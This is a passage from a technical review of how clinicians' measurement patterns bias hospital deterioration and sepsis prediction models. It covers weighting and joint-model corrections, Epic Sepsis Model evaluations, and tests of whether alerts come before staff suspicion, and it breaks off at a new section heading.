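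Sisk and colleagues support using measurement patterns for prediction by citing earlier research in which the timing of a laboratory test predicted death better than its result. Statisticians developed inverse intensity weighting, and much of the work on joint models, for explanation, where the aim is to remove bias from estimates such as the effect of a drug. Success at that task does not establish that a method predicts deterioration well.

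### Inverse intensity weighting

Inverse intensity weighting gives less weight to measurements from patients whom staff measure often. As Pullenayegum explains, the analyst first estimates the measurement rate, or intensity, from the patient's recorded history Z:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(γZ(t))

Here λ₀(t) is a baseline rate that all patients share, and γ describes how much each item in the history raises or lowers it. The analyst then weights each measurement by the inverse of its rate. The usual version leaves out the shared baseline, so the weight is

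w(t) = exp(−γZ(t))

Suppose one patient has hourly checks and a pulse of 110 at each of them, while another has 12-hourly checks and a pulse of 70 both times. The average of the 26 readings is

(24 × 110 + 2 × 70) ÷ 26 = 107

If each reading from the first patient has a weight of 1/24 and each reading from the second has a weight of 1/2, both patients have a total weight of 1. The weighted average is (110 + 70) ÷ 2 = 90.

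In the training data from the ward of 1,000 patients, which had one row per set of vital signs, 20% of the rows ended in deterioration. The same weights would bring this back to the true 5%, but they change only how much each row counts. If a row contains the highest pulse of the day, that maximum still comes from 24 readings for one patient and 2 for another.

When weights are awkward to use, Pullenayegum suggests multiple outputation, a more careful form of random thinning. The analyst keeps each measurement with a probability inversely proportional to the rate of measurement, so about as many readings remain for a patient with 24 as for a patient with 2. The analyst repeats the deletion many times and combines the results, so that every reading contributes to some of the analyses.

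Vader, in *Informed presence in electronic health record data*, applied inverse intensity weighting to the records of children who had received organ transplants. The analysis tested whether steroid treatment increased the rate at which cytomegalovirus, a common virus that is dangerous after a transplant, appeared in their blood. Without weighting, the rate was 1.91 times as high with steroids (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.47). With weighting, the ratio fell to 1.49 (0.80 to 2.78), and the interval included 1, which would mean no effect.

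The correction affects the conclusion, but nobody knows the true ratio, so the lower figure is not necessarily the better one. The study also concerns a treatment effect, and its measurements were not vital signs. Results can be sensitive to the choice of weights, too. In *Estimation of the marginal effect of antidepressants on body mass index* (2021), replacing a simple weight with a more elaborate one changed the estimated effect of citalopram by about 50%.

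### When suspicion rests on unrecorded cues

Weighting works only if the recorded history accounts for any link between the measurement rate and the value that staff would find. If Y is the patient's current pulse, the condition is

λ(t | Z, Y) = λ(t | Z)

In other words, among patients with the same recorded history, those with a fast pulse must be no more likely to be checked now than those with a normal one. This condition fails if a nurse checks a patient because their skin looks grey and nobody recorded the skin colour.

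Suppose 100 patients have identical records at noon. Nurses check all 20 of the patients whose skin looks grey in the next hour, and 20 of the other 80:

| | Patients | Checked | Average pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey skin | 20 | 20 | 110 |
| Normal skin | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The average pulse of all 100 patients is 86, but the average of the 40 recorded readings is 95. Nothing in the records shows which patients were more likely to be checked, so the estimated chance of a check is 40% for everyone. Every reading therefore has the same weight, and the weighted average is still 95. If nurses had recorded skin colour, readings from grey-skinned patients would have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 4, and the weighted average would be the correct 86.

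*Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* gives the general rule that the weighting model should include everything that might affect when measurements happen. On a hospital ward, that would include everything that makes a nurse worry about a patient.

In *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects*, Yang, Shi and Mukherjee (2026) compared 21 methods, including one of their own, on simulated records of outpatient visits in which the true effect was −0.5. When only recorded factors determined the timing of visits and tests, inverse intensity weighting was off by about 0.004. When an unrecorded trait influenced both, it was off by about 0.51, enough to cancel the effect. A standard model with no correction was off by only 0.19.

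A partial correction can therefore be worse than none. Yang, Shi and Mukherjee attribute this to a second decision that weighting does not account for, which is whether a patient who visits the clinic has the test. The same problem affects blood tests in hospital, but it applies much less to vital signs on wards such as Portsmouth's, where the software accepts only complete sets. The error may differ in size for vital signs, but unrecorded cues are still a problem there.

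### Joint models

When the recorded history is not enough, Pullenayegum recommends considering joint models. A joint model assumes that each patient has an unmeasured characteristic, U, that affects several things at once. A simple version for a ward would have three equations:

- measurement rate = λ₀(t) × exp(γZ + σU)
- pulse = b(t) + βZ + θU + random variation
- log-odds of deterioration = a + cZ + dU

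If σ, θ and d are all positive, patients with a high U have more checks, a faster pulse and a greater risk of deterioration. U is unobserved, but the model can estimate it. A patient who has had more checks than expected from the recorded history probably has a high U, which the third equation converts into a higher risk. The calculation with 14 sets of vital signs works the same way, except that its U has only two values, in trouble or not.

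Yang, Shi and Mukherjee propose a method that uses a shared variable, U, to model the timing of visits, the decision to test and the test results. In one simulated scenario, weighting was off by 0.51 and their method by 0.001. That scenario favoured their method, because the simulated visits and tests followed equations of the same form as the model's.

Another of their scenarios is closer to hospital practice because each test result affected how soon the patient came back, much as each NEWS2 score determines when the next check is due. In this scenario, the joint model was off by 0.33, two-thirds of the true effect, while the standard model was off by 1.07. The decision to test depended only on recorded factors, so the joint model's error came mainly from its incorrect equation for the visits.

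*Shared parameter modeling of longitudinal data allowing for possibly informative visiting process* also found that the equation for visits has to be good. In its simulations, ignoring the visits led to overestimates of the test results, but a very simple visit equation that did not allow for unexplained differences between patients also gave seriously biased results. Adding information about earlier visits largely solved the problem.

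In Yang, Shi and Mukherjee's model, each patient's hidden condition, U, is fixed. This may be reasonable for a person's general health over several years of clinic visits, but a stable hospital patient can be in danger within hours, so a ward model needs a hidden condition that can change.

### A hidden condition that changes over time

Alaa, Hu and van der Schaar (2017), in *Learning from Clinical Judgments*, built such a model for general wards at a large American medical centre. They used records of 21 vital signs and laboratory tests from 6,094 hospital stays, each of which ended in either an unplanned transfer to intensive care or discharge. Staff measured deteriorating patients more often in the last day before transfer than other patients in the last day before discharge, and the gap widened as the end of the stay approached.

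In the model, every patient is in one of four hidden states. State 1 is stability, which leads to discharge, and state 4 is deterioration, which leads to intensive care. States 2 and 3 lie in between, and patients can move between them. Alaa and colleagues used a semi-Markov model, in which the chance of leaving a state can depend on how long the patient has been in it, unlike in an ordinary Markov model. A patient who has just entered a state may therefore have a different outlook from one who has been in it for two days.

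Each state has its own typical vital signs and test results, and its own measurement rate. The rate follows a Hawkes process, in which each measurement makes another more likely for a while:

λ(t) = λ_base + α × Σ exp(−β(t − tₘ))

The sum covers the times tₘ of all the measurements since the patient entered the current state. Each one raises the rate by α, and the increase then fades at a speed set by β. From the values that Alaa and colleagues estimated, one can calculate how the two final states differ:

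| | Stable | Deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline rate per hour | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Increase right after a measurement | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Time for the increase to halve | 5 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Average measurements per day | 14 | 22 |

Most of the difference comes from the baseline. Even in the deteriorating state, only about one measurement in eight directly triggers another. The Hawkes process is also an odd choice for scheduled checks, because taking a set of vital signs at 10:00 usually makes another set at 10:10 less likely. It suits cases where a worrying result leads to a series of further checks.

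To train the model, Alaa and colleagues first looked for moments when the values or the gaps between measurements changed abruptly, and divided each stay at those points. They knew how each stay had ended, so they could estimate the two final states directly. They then used an iterative procedure to estimate the states in between. For a new patient, the risk score is the probability of ending in state 4:

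risk = Σ P(patient is now in state i) × P(a patient in state i ends in state 4)

For example, a patient might have a 70% chance of being in state 2 and a 30% chance of being in state 3. If 10% of patients in state 2 and 50% of those in state 3 end in state 4, the patient's risk of ending in state 4 is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 22%.

One cardiac patient spent a week on the ward before a cardiac arrest. When the researchers trained the model without the timing of measurements, it placed the start of deterioration 10 hours before the arrest, when the patient's heart rate fell below 60. When they included timing, it placed the start 40 hours before the arrest, when staff began to check the patient more often, so the extra 30 hours came from the staff's own concern.

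Alaa and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 stays and tested it on 1,094 later ones. They call their measure of performance an AUROC, but it is the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Method | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state model | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.37 |
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | 0.27 |
| Rothman index, a commercial score then in use at the hospital | 0.26 |
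| MEWS | 0.18 |

At a threshold where the model detected half of the transfers, 35% of its alerts were correct, and they came an average of eight hours before the transfer.

The model used measurement times during training, to learn which vital signs and test results belong to each state, but did not use them when scoring the test patients, so these results do not come from counting how often staff measured those patients. Alaa and colleagues left measurement times out of the scoring because a risk score changes what staff do. If a high score leads nurses to check a patient more often, and more frequent checks raise the score, the score can keep rising even though the patient's condition has not changed.

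This is an attractive compromise between using recording frequency and removing it. The staff's judgment helps the model recognise early deterioration, but a new patient's score depends on that patient's measured values. It is unclear how much the timing helped. Results with and without it are compared only for the cardiac patient, and the hidden-state model also differed from its competitors in other ways. For example, it handled irregular times directly, while the other machine-learning methods received hourly values with the gaps filled in. Both of the model's possible endings depend on staff decisions, and neither covers a patient who dies on the ward.

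### A network that predicts the next measurement

Neural networks can model the observation process with fewer assumptions about its form. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network, called DeepJoint. In the paper, "clinical presence" means the observation process, and a clinical presence shift is a change in when or what staff measure, while the patients and their underlying risks stay the same. Such a shift can change how the recorded values relate to the outcome, as when a hospital starts testing healthy patients for lactate.

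DeepJoint is a recurrent network whose inputs are laboratory results, missingness indicators and the time between tests. It summarises the record as a list of numbers, from which three smaller networks make predictions:

- when the next tests will happen
- which of 21 tests they will include
- how long the patient will survive

During training, errors in all three predictions change the shared summary, so the summary has to contain information about the observation process as well as survival. In *DeepJoint*, an earlier version of the work, Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues (2022) also had the network predict the next test results.

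The argument for extra predictions rests partly on a theorem about networks with several tasks. If the tasks are unrelated in a specific mathematical sense and certain other conditions hold, the effect of a small change in the input is proportional to 1/√M, where M is the number of tasks. With three tasks instead of one, the effect would be 42% smaller. But the theorem covers only infinitesimally small changes. Jeanselme and colleagues acknowledge that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be so small, and Portsmouth's change from four-hourly to hourly checks for a score of 5 was clearly larger.

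The researchers evaluated DeepJoint on 31,692 intensive-care patients at one hospital in Boston, using laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict survival afterwards. They chose laboratory tests over vital signs because intensive-care equipment collects many vital signs semi-automatically, so the timing of those readings may reveal less about what staff think. To see what happens when practice changes, they also trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend patients, and vice versa.

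The results below are C-indexes, a version of the AUROC for survival times. A C-index is the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for whichever of two patients dies sooner.

| Model | Same mix of days | Weekday to weekend | Weekend to weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest results plus a count of each test | 0.748 | 0.687 | 0.722 |
| Recurrent network with indicators and time gaps as inputs | 0.744 | 0.697 | 0.708 |
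| DeepJoint | 0.739 | 0.703 | 0.726 |
| Recurrent network with results only | 0.727 | 0.674 | 0.700 |
| Recurrent network with hourly averages | 0.721 | 0.669 | 0.711 |

When practice stayed the same, predicting the observation process did not improve accuracy, and a simple count did best. DeepJoint came first in both transfers, but it led the next best model by only 0.006 for weekend patients and 0.004 for weekday patients. The standard deviation of each weekend result was about 0.02. DeepJoint's clearest gain was over the network with the same inputs, which it beat by 0.018 on weekday patients, about three times the standard deviation. These standard deviations come from resampling the test patients, so they leave out variation from retraining the networks.

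Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the observation process makes models less reliable when practice changes. This contradicts a main argument for removing recording frequency, but the evidence is mixed. The two networks without timing information did worst on weekend patients, although one of them, which used hourly averages, did slightly better on weekday patients than the network with indicators and time gaps. Weekend patients were also sicker (15.2% died, compared with 12.7% of weekday patients), so the test did not isolate changes in recording practice.

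### Reliance on staff and untested assumptions

A model that includes an equation for the measurement rate still depends on staff noticing which patients are in trouble. In the first ward example, the model gives a patient who is in trouble but has only two sets of vital signs in a day a 0.05% probability of being in trouble, a hundredth of the starting 5%. The calculation is correct if staff check patients in trouble twice as often, but it gives the wrong answer for a patient whose trouble they have missed. DeepJoint can make the same error because it receives measurement times as inputs. The score from Alaa and colleagues is less prone to it because it ignores measurement times at the bedside, but staff attention still influenced what the model learned to recognise as deterioration.

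DeepJoint would also be vulnerable to the feedback loop between scores and checks. Alaa and colleagues suggest that a future model could include the displayed risk score in the equation for the measurement rate. The model could then, in principle, discount the checks that its own alerts had caused. Developers would need records from wards where staff could already see the score to estimate its effect on the measurement rate.

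The hidden characteristic U can also stand for several things, because it accounts for whatever makes staff check one patient more often than the equation predicts. A nurse may be worried about the patient, the bed may be next to the nurses' station, or a relative may keep asking for help. If the equation treats all three reasons alike, the model will overestimate the risk for patients with convenient beds and underestimate it for those nurses are worried about.

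The extra complexity of a joint model may bring little benefit. Sisk and colleagues cite two studies of repeatedly measured inputs in which joint models predicted hardly better than simple summaries. Neither result rules out an advantage in some hospitals, but before adopting a joint model, a developer should compare it with a simpler model that uses a count of the measurements.

The hardest assumption to check is that the model correctly accounts for the difference between patients who were measured and similar patients who were not. A hospital cannot test this with existing records, but it could measure the vital signs of a random sample of patients at random times and compare them with the model's predictions. If each set of measurements takes about five minutes, 500 extra sets would take roughly 42 hours of staff time.

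## Do the predictions come before the staff's own suspicion?

The three approaches differ on whose suspicion a prediction has to precede. CONCERN passes nurses' worry on to doctors, so its predictions only have to come before the doctors suspect deterioration. A model meant to find patients nobody is worried about has to predict deterioration before either nurses or doctors suspect it. Models of the observation process can have either requirement, depending on how much they rely on the timing of checks.

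Hospitals don't record when a nurse or doctor first becomes suspicious, so researchers have to test for it indirectly. They can measure how well staff actions alone predict the outcome, delete measurements from the record, compare patients whom staff check equally often, or discard predictions made after the first sign of suspicion.

### Staff actions as a baseline

If a model that receives only staff actions is nearly as accurate as one that receives the whole record, the second model's accuracy is poor evidence that staff learn anything new from it. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, used hospital charges to build a model based on staff actions. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, leaving out stays of a single day. The charges list the tests, drugs and procedures each patient received,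 but contain no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. They gave a recurrent network the charges from the first calendar day, along with details such as age and type of admission.

The researchers compared its AUROCs with the best published results from models that had the full record, including vital signs and notes:

| Outcome | Charges only | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
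| Stay of about a week or longer | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charges model had less data than the full-record models. For a patient who arrived at 23:30, it had half an hour of data, whereas the full-record models always had 24 hours. According to *Behind the paper*, the researchers' summary, it had about 120 data items per patient, against 217,000 in the full records.

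Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models about as accurate as the charges model may be getting much of their accuracy from what clinicians already think. They suggest that a model should have to beat this baseline before it is used to guide decisions about individual patients. That is a sensible minimum, but for death the charges model ranks 11% of pairs wrongly and the full-record model 5%, a larger gap than is apparent from their AUROCs. The comparison is also limited because the full-record models came from only two hospitals, with different patients from the charges model's.

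Two models can also reach similar accuracy from different information. A patient in shock has low blood pressure and a billing charge for a drug that raises it. One model could predict that patient's death from the blood pressure alone, and another might do equally well from the charges alone. The charges-only baseline therefore shows only how much staff actions could contribute to a model's accuracy.

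Some evidence suggests that the staff's suspicion can contribute a lot to a model's predictions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at an unusual hour were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count. They also describe how a model could mislead a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. If the model has learned to associate the order with danger, it may still predict a high risk, and the doctor may then look for a problem that isn't there.

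For recording frequency, the equivalent baseline would use only the times of measurements. The timestamps-only classifier for intensive care is close to this, though it also used the times of orders and notes, and only 9% of its alerts were correct. Someone developing a model for wards could train a similar baseline on the number of sets of vital signs, the gaps between them and the time of day. If the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.83 and the full model 0.85, the developer would have little reason to think that the full model predicted deterioration before the nurses suspected it.

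### Deleting measurements and comparing similar patients

Developers can test whether a trained model relies on recording frequency by changing how many measurements a patient has while keeping the values the same. Suppose a patient had a pulse of 88 at 06:00, 08:00, 09:00 and 10:00. The developer deletes the 08:00 and 09:00 readings and reruns the model for 10:15. The latest, highest and lowest pulse are still 88, so if the predicted risk falls from 12% to 7%, the model must have been using the number of readings or the gaps between them.

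Because real readings vary, deleting them at random removes information about the patient as well as reducing the number of readings. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* cuts the measurements to a half and then a quarter, so accuracy could fall for either reason. Further experiments separate the number of measurements from their timing. Some keep about a quarter of each patient's measurements, chosen at random, mostly from the latest, or from across the whole 48 hours. Another deletes the last 12 hours of values and compares the result with deleting the same number at random. To isolate the effect of the count, a ward developer would also need to keep the latest, highest and lowest value of each vital sign.

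A deletion test can show that a model depends on recording frequency, but not whether its predictions come too late. CONCERN would fail the test because it is designed to use recording frequency, yet it might still alert a doctor in time. A model that passes can still be affected by staff suspicion, because nurses' worry influences which values are recorded.

A second approach is to group patients by recording frequency and calculate the AUROC within each group. In the ward of 1,000 patients, the flag for close watching had an AUROC of 0.85 overall but only 0.5 within each group. Suppose a better model also uses vital signs. It still ranks every closely watched patient above everyone else, but within each group it ranks 70% of pairs correctly. Its overall AUROC is

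0.72 + 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.90

The overall AUROC has risen by only 0.05, although the model has gone from useless to moderately useful for patients whom staff are not watching closely. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure could easily miss the difference between the two models.

However, a low AUROC within a group isn't proof that a model relies on staff. Patients on hourly checks are mostly quite ill, and patients with similar risks are harder for any model to rank. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in a Massachusetts health system. Its AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, a decline they attribute to the narrower range of risk among sicker patients. A fairer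 test would compare two models within the same group, one with recording frequency as an input and one without it.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The most direct test uses a recognition proxy, a timestamped event that researchers take as the first evidence that staff suspected a problem, such as an order for a blood culture. The researchers discard every prediction made after the proxy and check whether the model is still accurate.

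Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied this test to the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that scored each patient every 20 minutes. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. As a proxy for the staff's suspicion, they used the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 85% of the sepsis stays, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

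They used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off, and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment planning | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The AUROC of 0.87 includes scores from after the patients had developed sepsis, so it does not test prediction. With the strictest cut-off, 5% of alerts were correct, about the same as picking patients at random.

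The result depended on which clinical order Kamran and colleagues used as the cut-off. The AUROC was 0.53 for predictions made before the first order for a blood culture and 0.61 for those made before the first order for fluids. Doctors order a culture when they suspect an infection, so the larger drop with that cut-off fits the idea that the model's predictions came after the doctors' suspicion. But the small drop with fluids doesn't show that the predictions came first. Only 29% of sepsis patients had an order for fluids, and it typically came a few minutes after they met the sepsis criteria, so this cut-off removed few predictions.

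Part of the drop to 0.47 has nothing to do with suspicion. A cut-off at the first order leaves the model with an earlier and sparser record. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders by then, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues trained a comparison model without orders. It used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits:

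| | Before sepsis criteria | Before the first sign of treatment planning | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

If the comparison model's drop came entirely from having less data, about 0.09 of the Epic model's drop would too, and the remaining 0.06 would come from its reliance on orders and treatments. This split is rough because the comparison model received vital signs, which nurses take more often when they are worried. Some of its drop could therefore reflect the loss of that signal. The comparison model also failed to predict sepsis before the first order, which suggests that removing staff actions from a model may not be enough to make its warnings early.

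Kamran and colleagues also grouped sepsis patients by number of orders. The Epic model did worse before the first order in every group, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose. This supports their conclusion, but they compared each group with all patients without sepsis, regardless of how many orders those patients had.

Using the highest score also lowers the AUROC when patients without sepsis have longer records, as in the Berlin data. In Michigan, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, enough for about 258 scores, all of which counted if the patient never had one of the proxy orders. Sepsis patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, enough for about 15 scores, and most had their first order sooner, which left even fewer. If scores were independent random noise, a patient with 15 would have a higher maximum than a patient with 258 in only 15 of every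 273 pairs, an AUROC of 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much weaker, but it can lower a useless model's AUROC below 0.5 or a slightly useful model's to about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.47 therefore doesn't prove that the model had no predictive ability before staff acted.

### The second version

A much larger study found a more favourable result for the second version of the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its proxy for the staff's suspicion was the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body-fluid culture. The cut-off was the time of that order, or the time the patient met the sepsis criteria if no order came first. With this cut-off, AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

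The two studies differ greatly in how long patients stayed, as this comparison of medians shows:

| Model and site | Stay, patients without sepsis | Time until sepsis criteria met | AUROC before criteria | AUROC before first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 86 hours | 5 hours | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Version 2, Michigan | 17 hours | 9 hours | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Version 2, Oregon | 24 hours | 7 hours | 0.85 | 0.82 |
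| Version 2, Emory (Atlanta) | 5 hours | 4 hours | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 5 hours | 5 hours | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Kamran and colleagues included only inpatients, while Wong and colleagues also included emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most people without sepsis in the second study therefore had few scores and little chance of a high maximum. The model could also reach a high AUROC by separating very ill people from those with minor complaints, which is an easier task. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 when they tested it hour by hour. Wong and colleagues also tested individual predictions, but they excluded scores after the first order only when they analysed each patient's highest score. Whether the model's hour-by-hour predictions come before staff suspect sepsis is still unknown.

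The second version appears to be better than the first. Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, so differences in length of stay can't explain the gap. Before patients met the sepsis criteria, the first version had AUROCs of 0.65–0.84, lower than the second at every site. The second also did better before the first order. The developers had addressed criticism of the first version, which used antibiotics as an input, and each health system had tuned the second version on its own past patients. But the second version still uses some staff actions. Dutta and colleagues list medication, procedures and nursing assessments among its inputs.

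The definition of sepsis also makes the second version's small drop less impressive. Both 2026 studies used Sepsis-3, the definition from the Boston study. It requires a culture and antibiotics, so the recognition proxy is part of the outcome's definition. Dutta and colleagues used a version in which sepsis begins at the culture or the antibiotics, whichever comes first. Discarding predictions made after either one removes almost nothing, and as expected, they found no drop in AUROC.

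Dutta and colleagues did find a drop when they used a different proxy for suspicion, the first lactate order. The AUROC before that order was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. They nevertheless report no significant loss of performance before staff recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. However, the two AUROCs may not be comparable, because the area under the precision-recall curve was higher in the lactate analysis (0.38, compared with 0.24 overall), probably because a larger share of its patients had sepsis.

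Doctors may also suspect sepsis well before a patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Clinicians may suspect sepsis more readily when reading a short case description than when working on a busy ward. Still, at two of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median warning time before patients met the criteria was shorter than seven hours (1.9 and 4.2 hours).

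Warning times before the first order were even shorter at every site, with medians from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. In Oregon, the median warning came 10.3 hours before patients met the criteria, but 3.4 hours before the first order. These medians cover only the patients whom the model flagged in time, at a threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

Staff could also see the second version's alerts during the study. If an alert leads a doctor to order a lactate test, the alert necessarily comes before the order. The alert was useful if nobody had suspected sepsis until then, but the timestamps would look the same if a nurse had already been worried for an hour. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived and that staff were used to alerts from the old one. These facts make it less likely that the model changed who counted as having sepsis, but the alerts could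 still have affected when doctors placed their orders. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff.

Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria within the first hour without a result from a blood count, which staff have to order. They did so because the developer considers the model unreliable for these patients, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

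There is therefore fairly good evidence that the second version outperforms the first before doctors place an order, but much weaker evidence that it can predict, at a given hour on a ward, which patients will develop sepsis that nobody yet suspects.

### Choosing a proxy and an independent reference

Yang and colleagues' framework is an attempt to make such claims testable. Yang and colleagues sort recognition proxies into four kinds, each with its own weakness:

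| Proxy | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documented suspicion | A worry written in the notes | Staff may write it down late or not at all |
| Investigation | Blood culture, lactate test, scan | May be routine screening |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, fluids, move to intensive care | Usually comes well after suspicion |
| Formal documentation | Diagnosis code, discharge diagnosis | Staff may add it days later |

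If the proxy for staff suspicion comes later than the suspicion itself, the model's predictions look earlier than they are. Yang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose the proxy before the analysis, repeat the test with plausible alternatives, and state how they treat routine orders and patients who have no proxy. They also warn against using the drop in AUROC to measure how much the model depends on clinical judgment. A cut-off changes which patients remain, how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model has to predict, any of which can change the AUROC.

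As the earlier example of the lactate test in intensive care showed, an alert can come well before an event and still be behind the staff. For an alert at time t_AI, a recognition proxy at t_r and an event at t_E, the warning time has two parts:

t_E − t_AI = (t_r − t_AI) + (t_E − t_r)

In that example, the alert came 115 minutes before the treatment, but the staff had suspected the problem 120 minutes before it, five minutes earlier than the alert. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can have a perfect AUROC even when its alerts come after the staff's suspicion. In their example, a clinician always knows which patients will have a complication and orders a test for exactly those patients. An hour later, the model raises an alert based on the order. Its predictions are all correct, and the alerts can come days before the complication, but always after the clinician has reached the same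 conclusion.

To claim that a model detects a change in the patient before staff do, researchers also need to know when the change became recognisable. They can't use the time of the outcome, because the timing of a transfer or diagnosis partly depends on when staff noticed. Yang and colleagues propose determining the time independently, using either validated rules or expert reviewers. The reviewers judge whether the patient has departed from the expected clinical course, using only what was in the record at each moment, without seeing the model's score or the patient's later course. The cases include both patients who later deteriorated and patients who didn't, so reviewers can't assume that every case ends badly.

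Three tests follow:

1. The reference has to be valid. Its criteria need a clinical basis, and researchers should report how often reviewers disagree.
2. The model has to identify the change reliably. Researchers compare its output with the reference for all the patients reviewed, and report calibration and the number of false alerts as well as how well it ranks patients.
3. The alert has to come before the recognition proxy. Researchers report how often it does, by how long, and whether the change was already recognisable.

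Suppose that reviewers assess a patient's record every four hours. They see nothing wrong at 10:00 but recognise a departure at 14:00, and a doctor orders a blood culture at 19:00. The change became recognisable at some point between 10:00 and 14:00, so the meaning of an alert depends on when it comes:

| Time of alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The model predicted a change that was not yet recognisable |
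| 12:00 | The change may or may not have been recognisable |
| 16:00 | The model recognised a visible change three hours before the order |
| 20:00 | The alert came after the staff had acted |

This procedure separates several claims that a single AUROC combines. It also takes a lot of expert time, because experts have to read the same record several times. Yang and colleagues suggest having second reviewers check only a sample, and they want the model to run without showing staff its scores, so that it can't influence them. Their paper is a proposal with mathematical arguments and doesn't apply the tests to patient data.

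Despite its name, the reference is also not fully independent of the staff's suspicion. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may rest on measurements that staff took because they were concerned. If a worried nurse takes four extra sets of vital signs, the reviewers have four more chances to find an abnormality, but they have no recent readings by which to judge an equally ill patient who was last measured that morning.

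### Extra checks can come before any order

The Epic studies tested whether predictions came before orders and treatments, but not whether predictions came before a change in how often nurses recorded vital signs. On a ward, that change may well come before the orders and treatments, because a nurse can take an extra set of vital signs without asking anyone, while a blood culture or antibiotics usually need a doctor's decision.

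For example, a nurse records a routine set at 10:00, and the next is due at 16:00. The patient's colour worries the nurse, who takes extra sets at 12:30 and 13:15. A model responds to the burst of checks with an alert at 13:20. The doctor orders a blood culture at 15:00. The alert comes 1 hour 40 minutes before the staff's suspicion if the proxy for suspicion is the order, but 50 minutes after it if the proxy is the first extra check.

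A model that relies on recording frequency could therefore pass the test that Wong and colleagues used. The second version of the Epic model may use this signal to some extent. Its decision trees accept missing values directly, and its inputs include vital signs and nursing assessments, so it could learn from whether staff had recorded them, but no published results show whether it does.

Hospitals with a fixed timetable could use the first set of vital signs taken clearly ahead of schedule as a proxy for when staff began to suspect deterioration. This is worth at least trying in any test of a ward model, alongside the usual orders. It would be noisy, since staff also take vital signs ahead of schedule after an operation or when a ward round is passing. The checkbox for concern on the south Wales wards is a more direct proxy, though some staff probably worried without ticking it.

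An earlier cut-off would leave the model with even less data, so a fall in AUROC alone would be hard to interpret. As in the Michigan study, researchers would need a comparison model at the same cut-off. Here, that model would use the same vital signs but no information about how often staff recorded them.

Another option is to make predictions before recording frequency can differ between patients. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, did this for sepsis in emergency departments. Nurses take vital signs from nearly everyone on arrival, before doctors order any tests. A model that used only these readings, age and sex had an AUROC of 0.77 on 499 patients excluded from its training data, and 0.74–0.79 in later patients at four hospitals. Adding three yes-or-no questions and an indicator of serious long-term illness raised the AUROC on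 the 499 patients to 0.83.

These figures are well above the Michigan comparison model's 0.51, although the patients were very different and about half of the 499 had sepsis. They suggest that vital signs contain some warning before staff start ordering tests, and that making one prediction per patient at a fixed point is a fairer way to look for it than taking the highest prediction over stays of unequal length. The equivalent on a ward would be to predict from the first routine set of vital signs in the morning and test only on patients who had no extra checks overnight.

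## Do the predictions hold when recording practice changes?

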